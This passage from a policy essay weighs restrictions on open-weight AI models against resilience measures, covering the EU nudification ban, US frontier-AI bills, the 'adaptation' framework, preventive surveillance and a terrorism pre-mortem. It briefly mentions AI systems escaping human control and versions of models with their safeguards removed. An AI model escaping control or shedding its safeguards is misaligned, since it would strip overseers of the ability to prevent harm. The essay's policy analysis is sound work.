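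Researchers who publish altered models for legitimate study would lose their anonymity too, and the most committed uploaders could move to sites that don't check them. Checking uploaders also wouldn't reveal what a model can do. Someone has to test the model to find that out, which is expensive when thousands of new versions arrive every month.

Companies that run open-weight models for other people can more easily prevent misuse because they can see the requests. The Combating Terrorism Center article also proposes obligations for these companies. A law could require them to keep filters on, watch for dangerous patterns and close abusive accounts, as the makers of hosted chatbots already do. This would matter most for the largest models. Few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.3, so many of its users have to rent one or pay a service.

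The duty would be harder to apply to businesses that rent out bare computers, since they usually can't see what their customers run. It would also be ineffective against services based in countries that tolerate them. Police can sometimes shut such services down, but Uren gives several examples of criminal services that came back. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program for delivering malicious software, in May 2024, but it had returned by October. He compares the work to mowing a lawn because it has to be repeated, though each operation delays the criminals and makes them trust one another less.

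### The EU ban and the American bills

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Before then, when a tool would undress anyone in a photo, the person pictured was safe only if the user chose not to use it or feared the criminal law. The ban makes the supplier responsible instead, whether it built the tool for this purpose or failed to add reasonable safeguards.

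Suppliers are much easier to influence than users because there are fewer of them and many have offices and bank accounts. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking its prohibitions. Even a small fee seems to have put off many Grok users, so a ban that removes the most convenient tools could deter many people who make fake nudes as a joke.

The ban will do less to stop people who already have an image model on their own computer. Some people will also turn to apps run from outside the EU, just as users of MrDeepfakes may have moved to other sites when it closed. The ban is only a few days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. The number of apps that disappear will be a poor measure of success, because a few remaining tools could make as many images as hundreds did before. Regular surveys of how many people have been victims would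 be a better measure.

The ban is also unusually easy to justify, because making fake nude images of strangers has almost no legitimate use. Lawmakers can't ban hacking or virology models without stopping useful work, so proposals for those models focus on testing, approval and liability.

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

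| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

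Approval is particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. It works only if the tests find the danger, including in versions with the safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment, instead of a choice between open and closed. They found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release a model openly, so a regulator would have to create them.

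Liability leaves the decision to the developer but makes a bad decision expensive, which gives large companies a strong reason to be careful. It is less effective against an individual who gives away an altered model and has no money to pay damages. The SAFE AI Act's rule might also miss much deliberate misuse, including attacks that users ask for, because it concerns actions that a model takes unintentionally, such as breaking into a company during a test.

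Any American law would be hard to apply to foreign developers. If Congress had required approval in August, Z.ai could still have published GLM-5.3 in China, and people in the US could have downloaded it. The requirement would have delayed American models without much reducing what attackers could obtain. An agreement between the US and China would close more of this gap than a stricter law in either country.

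### Reducing the damage from an attack

People can also prepare for the attacks that these controls fail to stop. Bernardi and colleagues call this "adaptation". They describe a chain of events in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it harmfully, causing an initial harm and later wider damage. Controls on models act on the development and spread of a capability, while adaptation aims to reduce the harmful use and damage that can follow once it has spread.

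Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal its secrets.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends the emails | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find; punish offenders reliably |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal gets into the company's files | Defence: warn staff about suspicious emails; require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files |
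| Wider damage | The criminal sells the secrets to a foreign state | Remedy: keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust them |

Defence and remedy do not depend on the attacker's choices. Avoidance still does in part, because punishment deters only people who fear it. Requiring a second person's approval protects the files from criminals, bored teenagers and careless employees. Bernardi and colleagues list remedies for attacks on power or water supplies, including backup systems, plans for rapid repairs, and compensation.

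Faster software updates are among the most useful defences against hacking, because a published fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers used to need 14 days to build an attack from a published fix, and AI cuts this to two. An organisation that takes 30 days to install fixes was exposed for 16 days and is now exposed for 28. One that takes three days had no exposure and now has one day. Slow organisations' exposure therefore grows most when attackers speed up, but they can remove most of the increase by updating faster.

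Many of the organisations that are slowest to install updates are also the least able to do so. Hospitals may run equipment that stops working after an update, and small councils may have nobody to install one. Governments could pay for this work, or require suppliers to update their products automatically. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people don't always adapt by themselves. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, and not only because people became more cautious.

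Adaptation helps less when the first harm is also the main one, as with a fake nude. Epidemics fall between that case and hacking, because preparations could save many lives, but most of them would come too late for the first victims.

### Restriction or resilience

Bostrom doubts that such preparations would be enough for technologies that let one person destroy a city or start a deadly epidemic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he therefore considers "preventive policing" on a scale no state has managed. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and officers step in when they see someone preparing an attack. He recognises that the same system could help a tyrant stay in power. He argues that a vulnerable world might need it, but does not claim that our world already does.

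Toner opposes permanent restrictions on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid, because any such ability soon becomes cheap. Bernardi and colleagues give GPT-3 as an early example. Training it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner is more hopeful about rules for whichever models are most advanced at the time, because they need enormous computing clusters.

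Toner acknowledges that her alternative, using the adaptation buffer to strengthen defences, may fail. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

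In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions also tend to grow. A government that limits one company's model to stop a capability from spreading will next need to control open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop. They consider a measure "extraordinary" if it takes effect before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it should be.

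Their historical examples support some of this. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Programs that automatically find software flaws were also free for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers. But those programs only found flaws, while AI agents can also help with the rest of an attack, so the comparison may understate how much agents help attackers.

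Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience even though it helps against many dangers. Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation between agencies, hospitals, schools and companies, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. This difficulty is a serious weakness in their proposal, as they partly acknowledge. If a government is too slow to protect hospitals before a capability spreads, a restriction that delays the spread by six months may be more useful than a better plan that nobody carries out.

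Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. This is a persuasive forecast about hacking but a less convincing reason to give up on delaying bad actors' access, since the wait for a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find thousands of vulnerabilities.

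The sides are closer on delay than their language suggests. Toner supports delaying open releases, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about irreparable harms that a single success could cause. Months of preparation help against these harms only if they produce a defence that nearly always works.

Each approach also has costs, and different people pay them.

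| Approach | Privacy | Research | Competition | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive surveillance | Almost none left | Scientists work under constant observation | Governments and their suppliers gain power | People keep the tools but lose the freedom to use them unobserved |
| Restricting models | Users and uploaders have to identify themselves | Outsiders can't freely study or modify the best models | Large companies can best afford approval and checks | Small organisations and people in excluded countries lose most |
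| Resilience | Some monitoring of networks and of orders for dangerous materials | Few limits, and more money for defensive work | Few limits on AI developers | Models stay widely available, but the public and potential victims pay for defences |

Kapoor and Narayanan say that one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies. Others then have to pay for the damage that these companies' products make possible, unless a tax or liability rule makes the companies pay part of it. Resilience can also involve restrictions. For example, its supporters want suppliers to screen DNA orders, which burdens customers and companies that have done nothing wrong.

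The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026 by Stephen Casper and co-authors, works backward from an imagined attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have led to it. The paper describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack.

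In an interview about the paper, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event as terrorism that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. He expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

This expectation focuses on choices that companies and governments can still change, but few outcomes would contradict it. Among leading models, only an attack that used a closed model with good safeguards would do so, and after an attack many people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. A fair test would require someone to rate each company's safeguards beforehand. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attacker had used, which may be impossible if it ran on a private computer that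 the attacker then destroyed.
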